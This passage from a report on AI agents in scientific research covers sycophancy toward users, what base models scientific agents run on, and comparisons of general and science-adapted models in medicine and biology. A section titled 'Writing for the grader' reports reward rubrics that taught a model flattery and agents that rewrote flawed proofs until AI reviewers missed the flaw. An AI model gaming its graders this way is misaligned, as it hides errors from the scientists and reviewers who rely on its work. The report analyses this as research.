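The result may not carry over fully to scientific work, because the messages included moral claims and people's beliefs about themselves. The small drop after technical conversation suggests that a scientific setting might help a little. The experiment also used invented people, so it can't measure how often an assistant agrees with a real scientist's mistaken hypothesis. *Known Good, Known Bad* cites a simulated classroom benchmark in which wrong suggestions from students made models, particularly small ones, less accurate.

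Developers can use the scaffold to reduce the risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for factual correction. In a research agent, developers could give the scientist's preferences to the part that proposes projects, but only the hypothesis and the data to the part that judges the evidence. This is the same remedy as hiding test scores from the part that selects experiments.

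### Writing for the grader

An agent can also learn to please whoever marks its work, often another language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking rubrics for 20 desirable values, including supportiveness and empathy. Their instructions didn't mention flattery, but some rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony, for instance, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

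They then trained copies of a small Llama model with these rubrics, and other copies with rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%. The gap is only 2.95 points, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values gave mixed results. So the experiment shows how a developer could introduce flattery by accident, but not how often this happens.

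The AI co-mathematician can fit its work to a grader without extra training. Its agents can rewrite a flawed proof until the AI reviewers stop finding the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this relatively rare but give no rate. A rate would be hard to measure because the reviewers miss the flaw in these cases.

### Would formal specifications remove the need?

If an assistant's guesses about people lead it to flatter them and misread their goals, scientists could instead state their tasks in a formal language that leaves nothing to guess. This would suit anyone who wants to keep models of people out of scientific AI for safety reasons.

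Research assistants can already do some tasks without modelling the people they work with. Ding and colleagues call theorem proving the purest case, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step by fixed rules. Once a mathematician has stated a theorem in Lean, the prover needs no information about who they are or which answer they hope for. Program search is similar if the score is sound. So is some laboratory work, such as maximising the output of a fluorescent protein, if someone has written down the budget, the permitted ingredients and the safety limits.

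But even in mathematics, a precise statement can be the wrong one. One of Bérczi's conjectures was false for n = 1 and n = 2, though it appeared to hold for larger n. A system that followed the specification literally could have reported a counterexample and stopped. The AI co-mathematician adjusted the conjecture and produced a proof, which mathematicians are still checking. Bérczi almost certainly wanted the conjecture fixed and proved, although that wasn't in the original statement.

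A participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* described a problem where "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A scientist has to specify one or the other, but may not know which they want until they have seen some results. Since these experts had an AI assistant draft their specifications, the system still had to infer what they meant, only at an earlier stage.

It helps to model the scientist before the search begins. Once they have approved the specification, the search can run without their profile, their hopes or their opinion of the latest result, so its results aren't shaped to please them. *MathCoPilot* (2026) divides the work in this way. A mathematician chooses a proof strategy and edits a blueprint, a flowchart of the claims that the proof needs. They can then hand any claim to an agent to prove, and the chart marks each claim as open, in progress or verified.

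Formal specifications are much less plausible for choosing a research question, reviewing a literature or generating hypotheses. A scientist could specify that a drug must be approved and reduce scarring in liver organoids, but would struggle to specify that it should be surprising, because surprise depends on what the scientist and their field already expect.

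## What scientific agents of 2023 to 2026 are built on

The number of scientific agents that start with a general model's ability to make inferences about people depends on what developers choose as a base. Ding and colleagues point out that surveys of the field mostly sort systems by autonomy, scientific domain or workflow. Their own survey has no column for the base either.

### A count of bases

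Their 24 runnable systems are still a good place to start because the selection method is public. They ran twelve families of search queries, found 125 distinct records and screened them down to 35 works, which yielded the 24 systems. Machine learning accounts for 19 of the 24, so the sample leans heavily towards it. CAMEO and a 2021 reviewing tool predate language-model agents, which leaves 22. The AI Scientist may be counted three times, because its two versions have separate entries and a third entry, "E2E AI Research", appears to be the *Nature* paper about it.

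The new count below covers only the five of those 22 systems with a confirmed base model, plus nine agents from biology, chemistry and materials science. To qualify, an agent had to do research rather than treat patients, and its base model had to be publicly documented. The list is incomplete, as other agents would also qualify.

Denario, described in *The Denario project* (2025), takes a project from idea to written paper. *LLM-ACES* (2026) searches for equations that describe how a system changes over time. PiEvo, described in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026), looks for better molecules and materials.

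| System | Year | Base | Extra scientific training of the base | Specialist tools and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the 22 systems* | | | | |
| ChemCrow | 2023 | GPT-4 | None known | Chemistry tools |
| The AI Scientist | 2024 | Several general models | None known | Machine learning code it edits |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 2025 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | None known | Machine learning code it writes |
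| Denario | 2025 | GPT, Gemini and Claude models | None known | Analysis code it writes |
| LLM-ACES | 2026 | GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-32B | None known | Equation fitting |
| *Added agents* | | | | |
| Coscientist | 2023 | GPT-4 | None known | Chemistry software, laboratory equipment |
| Biomni | 2025 | Probably Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None known | DiffDock, drug-property predictors |
| Co-Scientist | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | None known | Literature search |
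| Robin | 2025 | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 | None known | Data-analysis software |
| Chalmers yeast system | 2026 | GPT-4o | None known | Logic program, regression, robots |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | 2026 | GPT-5 | None known | Laboratory robots |
| Anthropic's enzyme search | 2026 | Claude | Not disclosed | DNA sequence database |
| The Little Scientist | 2026 | GLM-4.7 | None known | Motif-finding code it writes |
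| PiEvo | 2026 | Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Flash | None known | Gaussian processes, surrogate models |

All 14 agents run on general language models, and none is known to use one adapted for science. At least eight use an OpenAI model, five use Claude and three use Gemini. At least four can run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At least five combine models from different developers or can switch between them.

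This evidence is weaker than it looks because well-documented systems may differ from the rest, and 17 of Ding and colleagues' 22 are missing. Even if the 14 were a random sample, almost a fifth of all agents could run on something else. If 19% did, the chance of finding no exceptions among 14 would still be about 5% (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). The count also doesn't measure how many scientists use each system or how good its results are.

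### Convergence in the controller

The count can't show that general models have taken over as controllers, because it includes only systems with a language model. Ding and colleagues define a research agent as a system driven by a language model, and the nine added agents also had to have one to be eligible. A fair test would start from every automated laboratory and discovery program, whatever controls it, including systems like CAMEO, which chooses its experiments using Bayesian statistics instead of a language model.

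Two agents clearly show the trend, though. The materials agent MASTER, described in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (2025), uses several language models to debate which atomic simulations to run and how to interpret them. AI used to contribute only the simulations, and people made those decisions. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, goes further and uses one agent design for earth, life and physical sciences. The paper criticises systems such as ChemCrow and Robin for building assumptions about a single field into their architecture.

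But a language model can sit in the loop without making the important choices. In PiEvo it proposes scientific principles and hypotheses that follow from them, and a statistical procedure decides which hypothesis to test. For each candidate h, the procedure estimates Δ(h), how far the result is likely to fall short of the best achievable, and I(h), how much the result would reveal about which principle is true. It then picks the candidate with the lowest value of:

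Δ(h)² / I(h)

Suppose one candidate is likely to fall 1 point short and would provide 0.05 units of information, while another is likely to fall 3 points short but would provide 0.9. Squaring the shortfall and dividing by the information gives 1/0.05 = 20 and 9/0.9 = 10, so PiEvo tests the second candidate, which has the lower value. In an example from Pu and colleagues, an agent that searches for superconductors and selects only for good results would keep refining the familiar copper-based family and might never try an iron-based one.

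PiEvo's solutions scored about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as those of an ordinary group of agents using the same language models. All four tasks used surrogate models, programs that stand in for real experiments, so the advantage may not carry over to a laboratory. PiEvo also predicts results partly from how similar the text of a hypothesis is to the text of a principle, which seems a rather unreliable guide to physics.

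LLM-ACES gives statistics a similar role. It collects new data where the predictions of its candidate equations differ most, because a measurement there can rule some of them out. It recovered the right form of the equation about 70% of the time on one benchmark with GPT-4o-mini and on another with Qwen3-32B. Both models were far behind the frontier in 2026. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also chooses experiments for their power to separate hypotheses, and it needed fewer experiments than earlier methods. Including the Chalmers system, at least four systems use a language model to suggest or translate ideas but leave much of the reasoning to logic or statistics, so "language-model agent" is an incomplete description of them.

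### Convergence in the base

The count is more informative about the choice of base model. Developers who wanted a language model could have chosen one adapted to science, but in these 14 cases they apparently didn't. The systems are scientific mostly because of their tools, data and instructions, rather than the model itself.

A scaffold can supply scientific expertise that the base model lacks, but it needs careful design, because adding outside knowledge doesn't automatically help. *ARIA* (2026) connected a language model to a database of relationships between a material's processing, structure and properties. Adding whatever the database returned gave a score of 0.337, compared with 0.340 for the model alone. The paper suggests that the model focused on one link in the causal chain and neglected the others. A version that took account of whether the chain was complete scored 20.6% higher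 than the model alone.

The best-known exception to the use of unmodified general models, among open models, is Intern-S1, released by the Shanghai laboratory in 2025 and cited in *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025). It handles text, images and scientific data such as molecular structures. Its developers started from Qwen3, a general model, and trained it on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific, so Intern-S1 is a general model adapted to science rather than one built only for science.

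Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025 with $300 million, plans to train its models on data that no one else has. The data would come from its own automated physics and chemistry laboratories and include failures that would never appear in a journal. If this works, it would seriously challenge the idea that the best general model is always the best base for a scientific agent. But a company can also train a general model on its own experimental data, as Intern-S1's developers did with scientific text, so having such data doesn't require starting from a science-only model.

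### Replacement of bespoke models

The evidence that general models are replacing bespoke ones is strongest for work that consists of reading. A systematic review gathers and assesses all the studies on a question, and researchers have long tried to automate the screening of those studies. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) found that earlier attempts relied on custom models, traditional machine learning and hand-written rules. In life sciences and medicine, the share of papers using large language models has recently approached 60%.

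*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) searched half a million papers across science as a whole for uses of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Language models made up only 25% of the uses it found, rising to 29% by 2024, and dominated only in psychology, economics and linguistics. These figures predate most of the agents in the table, so the share may be much higher now. But language models probably had not replaced most other kinds of foundation model in the natural sciences by 2024.

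General models are also improving bespoke models, as they did with the protein model Kermut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four coding agents on improving published machine learning methods across 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average gain, 10.4%, but three benchmarks account for most of it, and its average gain on the other 17 was just under 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.6% and was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus. A typical gain is modest, but each one gives scientists a better specialist model and less reason to switch to a general one.

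### Why developers choose general models

Scientists, papers, laboratory protocols and software manuals all use natural language, so a model that can read it can connect tools that were never designed to work together. Coding ability also helps connect them, because most scientific software already accepts code. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of hackathon projects in materials science and chemistry, includes an assistant called LARA-HPC for running simulations on supercomputers. It has to work with a laboratory's own software, which was not in any general model's pretraining data. It reads the documentation, writes the code and checks it automatically before submitting the job. This is much more practical than training a new model every time the laboratory changes its software.

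Developers can also swap in a better model when one appears. Denario lets users choose from more than a dozen models, and its makers say adding others is easy. The makers prefer Gemini and OpenAI models for coding, and Claude or OpenAI's reasoning models for criticism. They chose these by trial and error rather than systematic testing, which suggests that the count partly reflects convenience.

Other developers rely on published test scores. *ADAM-1*, which describes a system for Alzheimer's research, justifies the choice of GPT-4o partly by the model's score of 89.2% on Japan's medical licensing examination. The score is some evidence of medical knowledge, but answering exam questions is very different from analysing the gut bacteria of people with Alzheimer's disease.

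Then there is the cost of training. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the active parameters times the tokens. Intern-S1 uses 28 billion parameters for each token, so its scientific training took about:

6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 583,000 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $1.2 million, excluding salaries, data, failed runs and the original training of Qwen3. The same money would pay for the model calls of about 390 projects at the $3,000 budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, so a university group with one research question would need a very good reason to train its own model.

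### Reasons to keep one's own model

The most pressing reason is privacy, especially for patient data and unpublished ideas. The dispute over Mario Rodríguez Mestre's conversations with Claude shows how hard it is to establish afterwards where an idea went. Developers can reduce the risk by contract. *AgentMD*, a clinical agent, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a service that complies with US health privacy law. *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, a Google paper, used Gemini partly to ensure that participants' data would not be used to train future models. Google could be sure of this because it controls Gemini, whereas most laboratories have to trust their supplier.

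Reproducibility is a stronger reason to use open-weight models than many developers seem to realise. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the validity of many experiments with language models depends on assumptions that researchers can check only with open-weight models. For instance, a closed model's training data might have contained the answers.

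The supplier of a general language model can also change or withdraw it. AgentMD's developers specified the June 2023 versions of their models and adjusted the settings to give the same answer each time. This is good practice, but it only works while those versions remain available. New releases make the problem worse. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measures how long papers keep adopting a model after its use peaks, and reports that this period is getting shorter. Its method misses models that laboratories use routinely in their software without citing them, and withdrawing those models would do the most damage.

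Paying per call is cheap for a short project, but program search can use hundreds of millions of tokens, so a laboratory that does such searches constantly may save money by running a model on its own computers.

All four reasons support keeping a copy of a model, but none requires training one or restricting it to science. An open-weight general model such as Qwen3-32B can run on a laboratory's own machines, stays the same unless someone changes it, and sends no data to a supplier. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that open weights aren't the same as open science, since the developer may still keep the training data secret.

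Developers of language-model systems mostly haven't chosen open-weight models. Of the papers on automated reviews covered by *PRISMA-LLM*, 84.1% used only proprietary or hosted models and 4.9% used only open-weight ones. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) found closed models in 57 of 83 cases in software engineering. Across all kinds of foundation model, however, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* found that scientists overwhelmingly used open weights. They had customised the model in 40% of those cases, compared with 18% for closed models. Scientists need a model's weights to modify it, but they can rent the strongest model available if they only want it to read papers or write code.

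## General models compared with science-adapted models

A laboratory that has a model's weights can train the model further on scientific material, but this is worth doing only if the result outperforms the newest general model. Published comparisons reach different results on whether science-adapted models do, partly because they compare different things.

To measure what scientific training contributes, a fair test would take two copies of one model, give only one of them the scientific training, and set both the same unseen tasks. Five things have to match:

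- the base, because a better starting model could explain the result
- the size, because larger models usually know more
- the date, because general models improve within months
- the tools, such as web search or a library of papers
- the compute, including how long each model can reason before it answers

A doctor choosing between two products only needs to know which gives better answers, but a developer deciding what to train also needs to know why, because a product may do better for reasons unrelated to its training.

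### Clinical products and general models

Most of the well-known comparisons come from medicine, and the early ones favoured specialist systems. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that off-the-shelf general models gave relevant and evidence-based answers to only 2% to 10% of the questions. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions using the medical literature, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, an agent that carries out comparative studies on request, did so for 58%. The reviewers weren't blinded, because the format of each answer revealed which system wrote it, but the gap between ChatRWD and the general models is too large for that to matter much. The study attributed the specialist systems' lead to retrieval and agents, which are tools rather than training.

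By June 2026 the result had reversed, according to a study in *Nature Medicine* by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York. They compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another product for medical professionals. Dennstädt describes three tests in *Medicine*. The first, MedQA, used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second, HealthBench, used 500 tasks scored against doctors' criteria. In the third, 12 US doctors rated answers to 100 real clinical queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

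| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google Search AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The exam scores are the least useful part of the comparison. Claude led OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) also reports peer reviewers' objection that general models learn from the answers to public benchmarks. A panel of three AI models assessed the benchmark answers.

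Oermann's team added the real queries in response to the reviewers. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study, although Ghassemi thought general models would have an advantage because they are more fluent and conversational. The general models scored about a third of a point higher. The doctors' safety ratings didn't differ significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

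Another blinded study, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, also rated a general system, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified as a medical device in Europe.

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract Oermann's study. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, been refused, and failed to disclose this. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the test on real queries. This is partly fair, because the team published its marking scheme and some sample questions but not the whole set. Neither complaint is evidence that the doctors' ratings were wrong.

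### The opposite result from OpenEvidence's own questions

A preprint soon reported the reverse. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The general models were Gemini 3.1 Pro again and two newer ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three could search the web. Each doctor judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer.

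The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it wins minus the percentage it loses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality, at 38.8%.

GPT-5.5 may have done worse because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its pairs, and every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because all three gave answers of about the same length.

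OpenEvidence collected the data, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company, and they agreed the plan in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and just over half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The lead was smaller among doctors without accounts, but it remained. The doctors also often disagreed with one another. Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale. On a stricter measure that corrects for chance, agreement was only 9% to 38%.

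The most likely reason for the conflict is that the questions came from different sources. Oermann's team took its queries from a version of GPT that NYU Langone provides to its doctors, and Feng's team took most of its questions from OpenEvidence. In each study, the better results came from the type of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors probably take different problems to different tools. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

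This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won on Feng's sample of HealthBench questions, though its win difference for accuracy was smaller, at 14.1%. In Oermann's study it had lost badly on HealthBench. Doctors compared pairs of answers in Feng's study, while AI models scored the answers in Oermann's. Feng and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. These ranked the systems quite differently from the doctors, and GPT-5.5 especially favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so a bias towards general models is an incomplete explanation too. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but outsiders can't check because the version Feng's team used had no version number.

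### Why the medical products say little about science-only training

The two studies disagree, but neither measures how medical training affects a model. The companies keep the base models, architectures and training of both clinical products secret, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes.

Test scores for a finished product don't separate the effect of its base model from the effect of the tools added to it. Suppose OpenEvidence runs on a year-old general model and adds a search of medical journals. It could lose to a new general model because its base is old, even if the journal search improves every answer. It could also win on source quality because of the search, even though its base had no medical training.

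Oermann's team accepts that it can't firmly explain its result, but suspects that the broader training data and faster development of the leading general models outweigh later specialisation in medicine. That's plausible, but it combines the data, the size of the model and its date, which are three of the factors that a fair test would separate.

The results provide even less evidence about science-only models, which are trained with other material deliberately left out. Neither study shows that any of its products was built this way. If a general model with a medical search tool loses to a general model without one, we learn something about the search tool but nothing about how a model trained only on scientific material would perform.

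### GPT-Rosalind and its base

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model available only to approved organisations, comes much closer to a fair test because its base model is public. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the June version began as GPT-5.5 and then received further training on life-science data. The two models should therefore be the same size, and OpenAI reports how many tokens each one used.

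The most widely quoted result comes from LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks that 173 scientists wrote with industry research in mind. In one task, the model receives data from a slide of cervical cancer tissue and must group the cells and recommend a targeted therapy. Each answer is scored on an average of 25 criteria and passes with at least 70% of the points. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives the same figures.

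The gains were smaller on OpenAI's other tests, which cover medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench), long analyses of genetic data (GeneBench), and how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the outcome (LabWorkBench).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, in the paper | 25.7% | 36.1% | 10.4 |
| LifeSciBench, in the system card | 58.8% | 63.4% | 4.6 |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 |
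| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 |
| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 |

The two LifeSciBench rows, which OpenAI published two weeks apart, can't both be the share of tasks passed under the same rules. They also don't match the paper's average scores, which are 51.9% for GPT-5.5 and 57.6% for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI may have changed the tasks, the marking or the pass mark in between.

The pass mark also makes the gain look larger, because an answer that improves from 68% to 72% of the available points goes from a fail to a pass. GPT-Rosalind passed 78 more tasks, which raised the pass rate by 10.4 points and is very unlikely to be luck, but the average score rose by only 5.7 points.

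OpenAI also built the test, which the system card says was meant to measure and improve GPT-Rosalind. Even if GPT-Rosalind never trained on the questions, the same company decided what a good answer looks like and trained the model to give good answers, so the test probably suits GPT-Rosalind better than an outsider's test would. On LABBench2, an outside benchmark of biology research tasks, the first version of GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on only six of 11 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

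### What the extra training improved

GPT-Rosalind improved most on tasks that require judgement. Its pass rate on translation tasks, which connect laboratory evidence to the treatment of patients, rose from 36.8% to 57.7%. On tasks that required caveats and proper handling of uncertainty, its result rose from 29.3% to 44.8%. But it barely improved at generating exact constructs, such as a DNA sequence that a laboratory could order. It also gained less on tasks with attached files or web links (21.9% to 28.1%) than on text-only tasks (29.9% to 45.1%).

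This pattern suggests that GPT-Rosalind learned a good deal about how drug developers want their questions answered. That is useful to a drug company, but it is different from learning more biology, which should have helped with the sequences too.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, unlike GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 declined some of the tasks, part of GPT-Rosalind's lead came from its willingness to answer. The system card gives no refusal rates, but we can work out how many refusals it would take to explain each gap completely. Suppose that a refusal always fails, and that GPT-5.5 would otherwise have done exactly as well as GPT-Rosalind. The share of refusals r would then be:

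r = 1 − (GPT-5.5's pass rate / GPT-Rosalind's pass rate)

For the LifeSciBench paper, r is 1 − 25.7/36.1, or 29%. It's hard to believe that GPT-5.5 refused that many ordinary drug-development tasks, so the training must have done something else as well. For MedChemBench, r is about 9%, and for GeneBench it is under 6%. A modest number of refusals could fully explain those two gains. Chance could also explain them, and we can't rule it out because the system card gives no margins of error.

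OpenAI's safety tests allow a rough comparison of extra computation with extra biology training. On a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols, GPT-5.5 scored 44.1% and GPT-Rosalind 53.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends about ten times as much computation on each answer as GPT-5.5, scored 49.6%. The extra computation therefore produced over half of GPT-Rosalind's gain over GPT-5.5 without extra biology training, though at a much higher running cost. On a similar test with well-known published protocols, GPT-Rosalind scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5.

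GPT-Rosalind's efficiency may be its clearest advantage on some work. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench. OpenAI now advertises the model this way, and readers can easily misunderstand the numbers. OpenAI's *Rosalind* claims a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. The system card's figures reproduce that number:

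(21.6 / 20.4) × (24,270 / 16,721) ≈ 1.54

The first fraction is the relative improvement in accuracy, about 6%. The rest comes from shorter outputs. For LifeSciBench, the advertised increase is only 4.42%, which matches the system card's scores of 58.8% and 63.4% rather than the better-known 25.7% and 36.1%.

### Whether later general models have caught up

GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best general model. Two newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.4% and 49.3% on MedChemBench, according to OpenAI figures relayed by the software company Vellum. If the test hasn't changed, both are about 20 points ahead of the June version of GPT-Rosalind. Sol scored 22 points higher than GPT-5.5, compared with the 2.4 points that the biology training had added.

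The comparison on LifeSciBench is less clear. Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%, but Vellum's summary doesn't explain what the percentages measure. If they are average scores or pass rates as the paper defines them, both models scored higher than the June GPT-Rosalind. If they follow the system card's method, Astra is still about three points behind it.

OpenAI has replaced GeneBench with a successor, GeneBench-Pro. OpenAI reports that Sol passed 28.7% of the new test's problems, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computation. Vellum reports 37.8% for Astra. These scores can't be compared with GPT-Rosalind's 21.6% on the original GeneBench.

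Adaptation can still be useful after a new general model comes out, since OpenAI can train the next GPT-Rosalind from a newer base and may regain the lead. But the developer has to keep repeating the training. In the LifeSciBench paper, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate by five points. The biology training raised it by roughly twice as much, on a test that OpenAI had designed around that training. On MedChemBench, the training helped far less than moving to the next general model did. A university group that adapts a model once and uses it for three years will probably fall behind newer general models.

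### Retrieval and the choice of tasks

A team can also specialise a system without training its model. An expert test on high-temperature superconductors, published in *PNAS* in 2026, compared a custom retrieval system with general products. A retrieval system finds relevant papers and gives them to a language model to read, so the test mainly concerns tools. If a physicist's hand-picked library improves the answers, it makes sense to build more libraries. The improvement would not be evidence for science-adapted models, because the library would also work with an unmodified general model.

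The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of model. On the SDE benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis planning, which is working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones. It scored only 0.23 on finding a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data, which record how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. Both are ordinary tasks for a chemist, yet the gap between the two scores is far wider than any gap between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better on both tasks. Still, GPT-5 would look much more capable at chemistry, and a bespoke tool much less necessary, on a benchmark of mostly planning questions than on one of mostly spectra.

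### What the general base contributes

GPT-Rosalind's scores measure what biology training adds to a general model, but not what the general model's broad training contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published a version without that training.

Comparing PaLM with Minerva, its mathematical adaptation, has the same limitation, because nobody gave Minerva's extra training to a science-only model of the same size. Intern-S1, the open model built on Qwen3, doesn't settle the matter either, because its abilities come from both stages of its training.

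Sandonas and colleagues (2026) consider the benefit of broad pretraining for materials science unproven, and the comparisons above give no reason to reject that view. The success of general models shows that broad pretraining is compatible with good scientific work, but not that the breadth caused it. The leading general models were also developed with far more money, data and computing power than any science-only model, and any of these could explain their lead. The benefit may still be real, and a developer who needs a working system this year has good practical reasons to start from a general model.

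Some older evidence favours narrow pretraining. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models pretrained on clinical notes could match or beat much larger models trained on general text. Models with only 345 million parameters did substantially better than general models prompted with instructions and examples. Part of that advantage came from training the small models on each task, which wasn't done for the prompted ones. Reading clinical notes is also a much narrower job than planning research, and the general models of 2023 were very weak by today's standards. But the result shows that a narrow model can be the better choice when the task is fixed and training examples exist.

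These comparisons do fairly little to isolate the effect of extra scientific training on a fixed base model. The one between GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 comes closest, but refusals and OpenAI's control of the main test make its result less clear. The medical studies compare whole products, which differ in base model, tools, date and writing style.

Testing science-only training would require two new models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing power, one on general text and the other only on scientific text. Both would then need the same instruction training, the same tools and a set of tasks that neither developer had written. The science-only model would run short of text sooner. Galactica's corpus was less than a tenth the size of Chinchilla's, so the experimenters would have to either repeat the scientific text many times or limit the general model to a similar amount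 of text.

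## Government science programs that use frontier models

Training two large models just to compare them would cost far more than most universities can afford, but a government could pay for it. So far, governments have spent their money on other things. The US Genesis Mission gives scientists access to commercial general models while a private company develops an open model for scientific work. The program's announcements mix signed agreements, promises and working systems.

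### What the order of November 2025 directs

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department, which oversees 17 national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, must combine its resources into one "American Science and Security Platform". The platform must provide computing power, scientific datasets, simulation tools, AI agents, equipment for automated experiments, and foundation models for specific scientific domains.

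The order therefore asks for scientific models trained on government data. It doesn't tell the laboratories to adopt commercial general models, though it does tell the department to set up partnerships with companies that have advanced AI. It also sets deadlines, counted from the date of signing:

- **60 days:** list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance.
- **90 days:** identify the available computing resources.
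- **120 days:** choose the first datasets and models.
- **240 days:** review the laboratories' robotic facilities.
- **270 days:** try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

All of this depends on money that Congress has already provided or might provide later, because an executive order can't create a budget.

The Energy Department announced 26 challenges in February 2026. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, it showed its Genesis Mission platform on 22 July, a month before the 270-day deadline, but only in a pre-recorded video, and some of the audience felt let down. The video shows what the platform is supposed to do, but is weak evidence that scientists were already using it on one of the challenges.

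### The 24 memoranda

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alongside chip makers, cloud companies and Periodic Labs. The signatories had either told the department they were interested or already had projects with it. The department promised that any products would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they won't depend on one company's technology.

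These memoranda commit the parties to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, coordinating work and discussing later agreements on specific projects. On that description, the memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to supply a model or the department to buy one.

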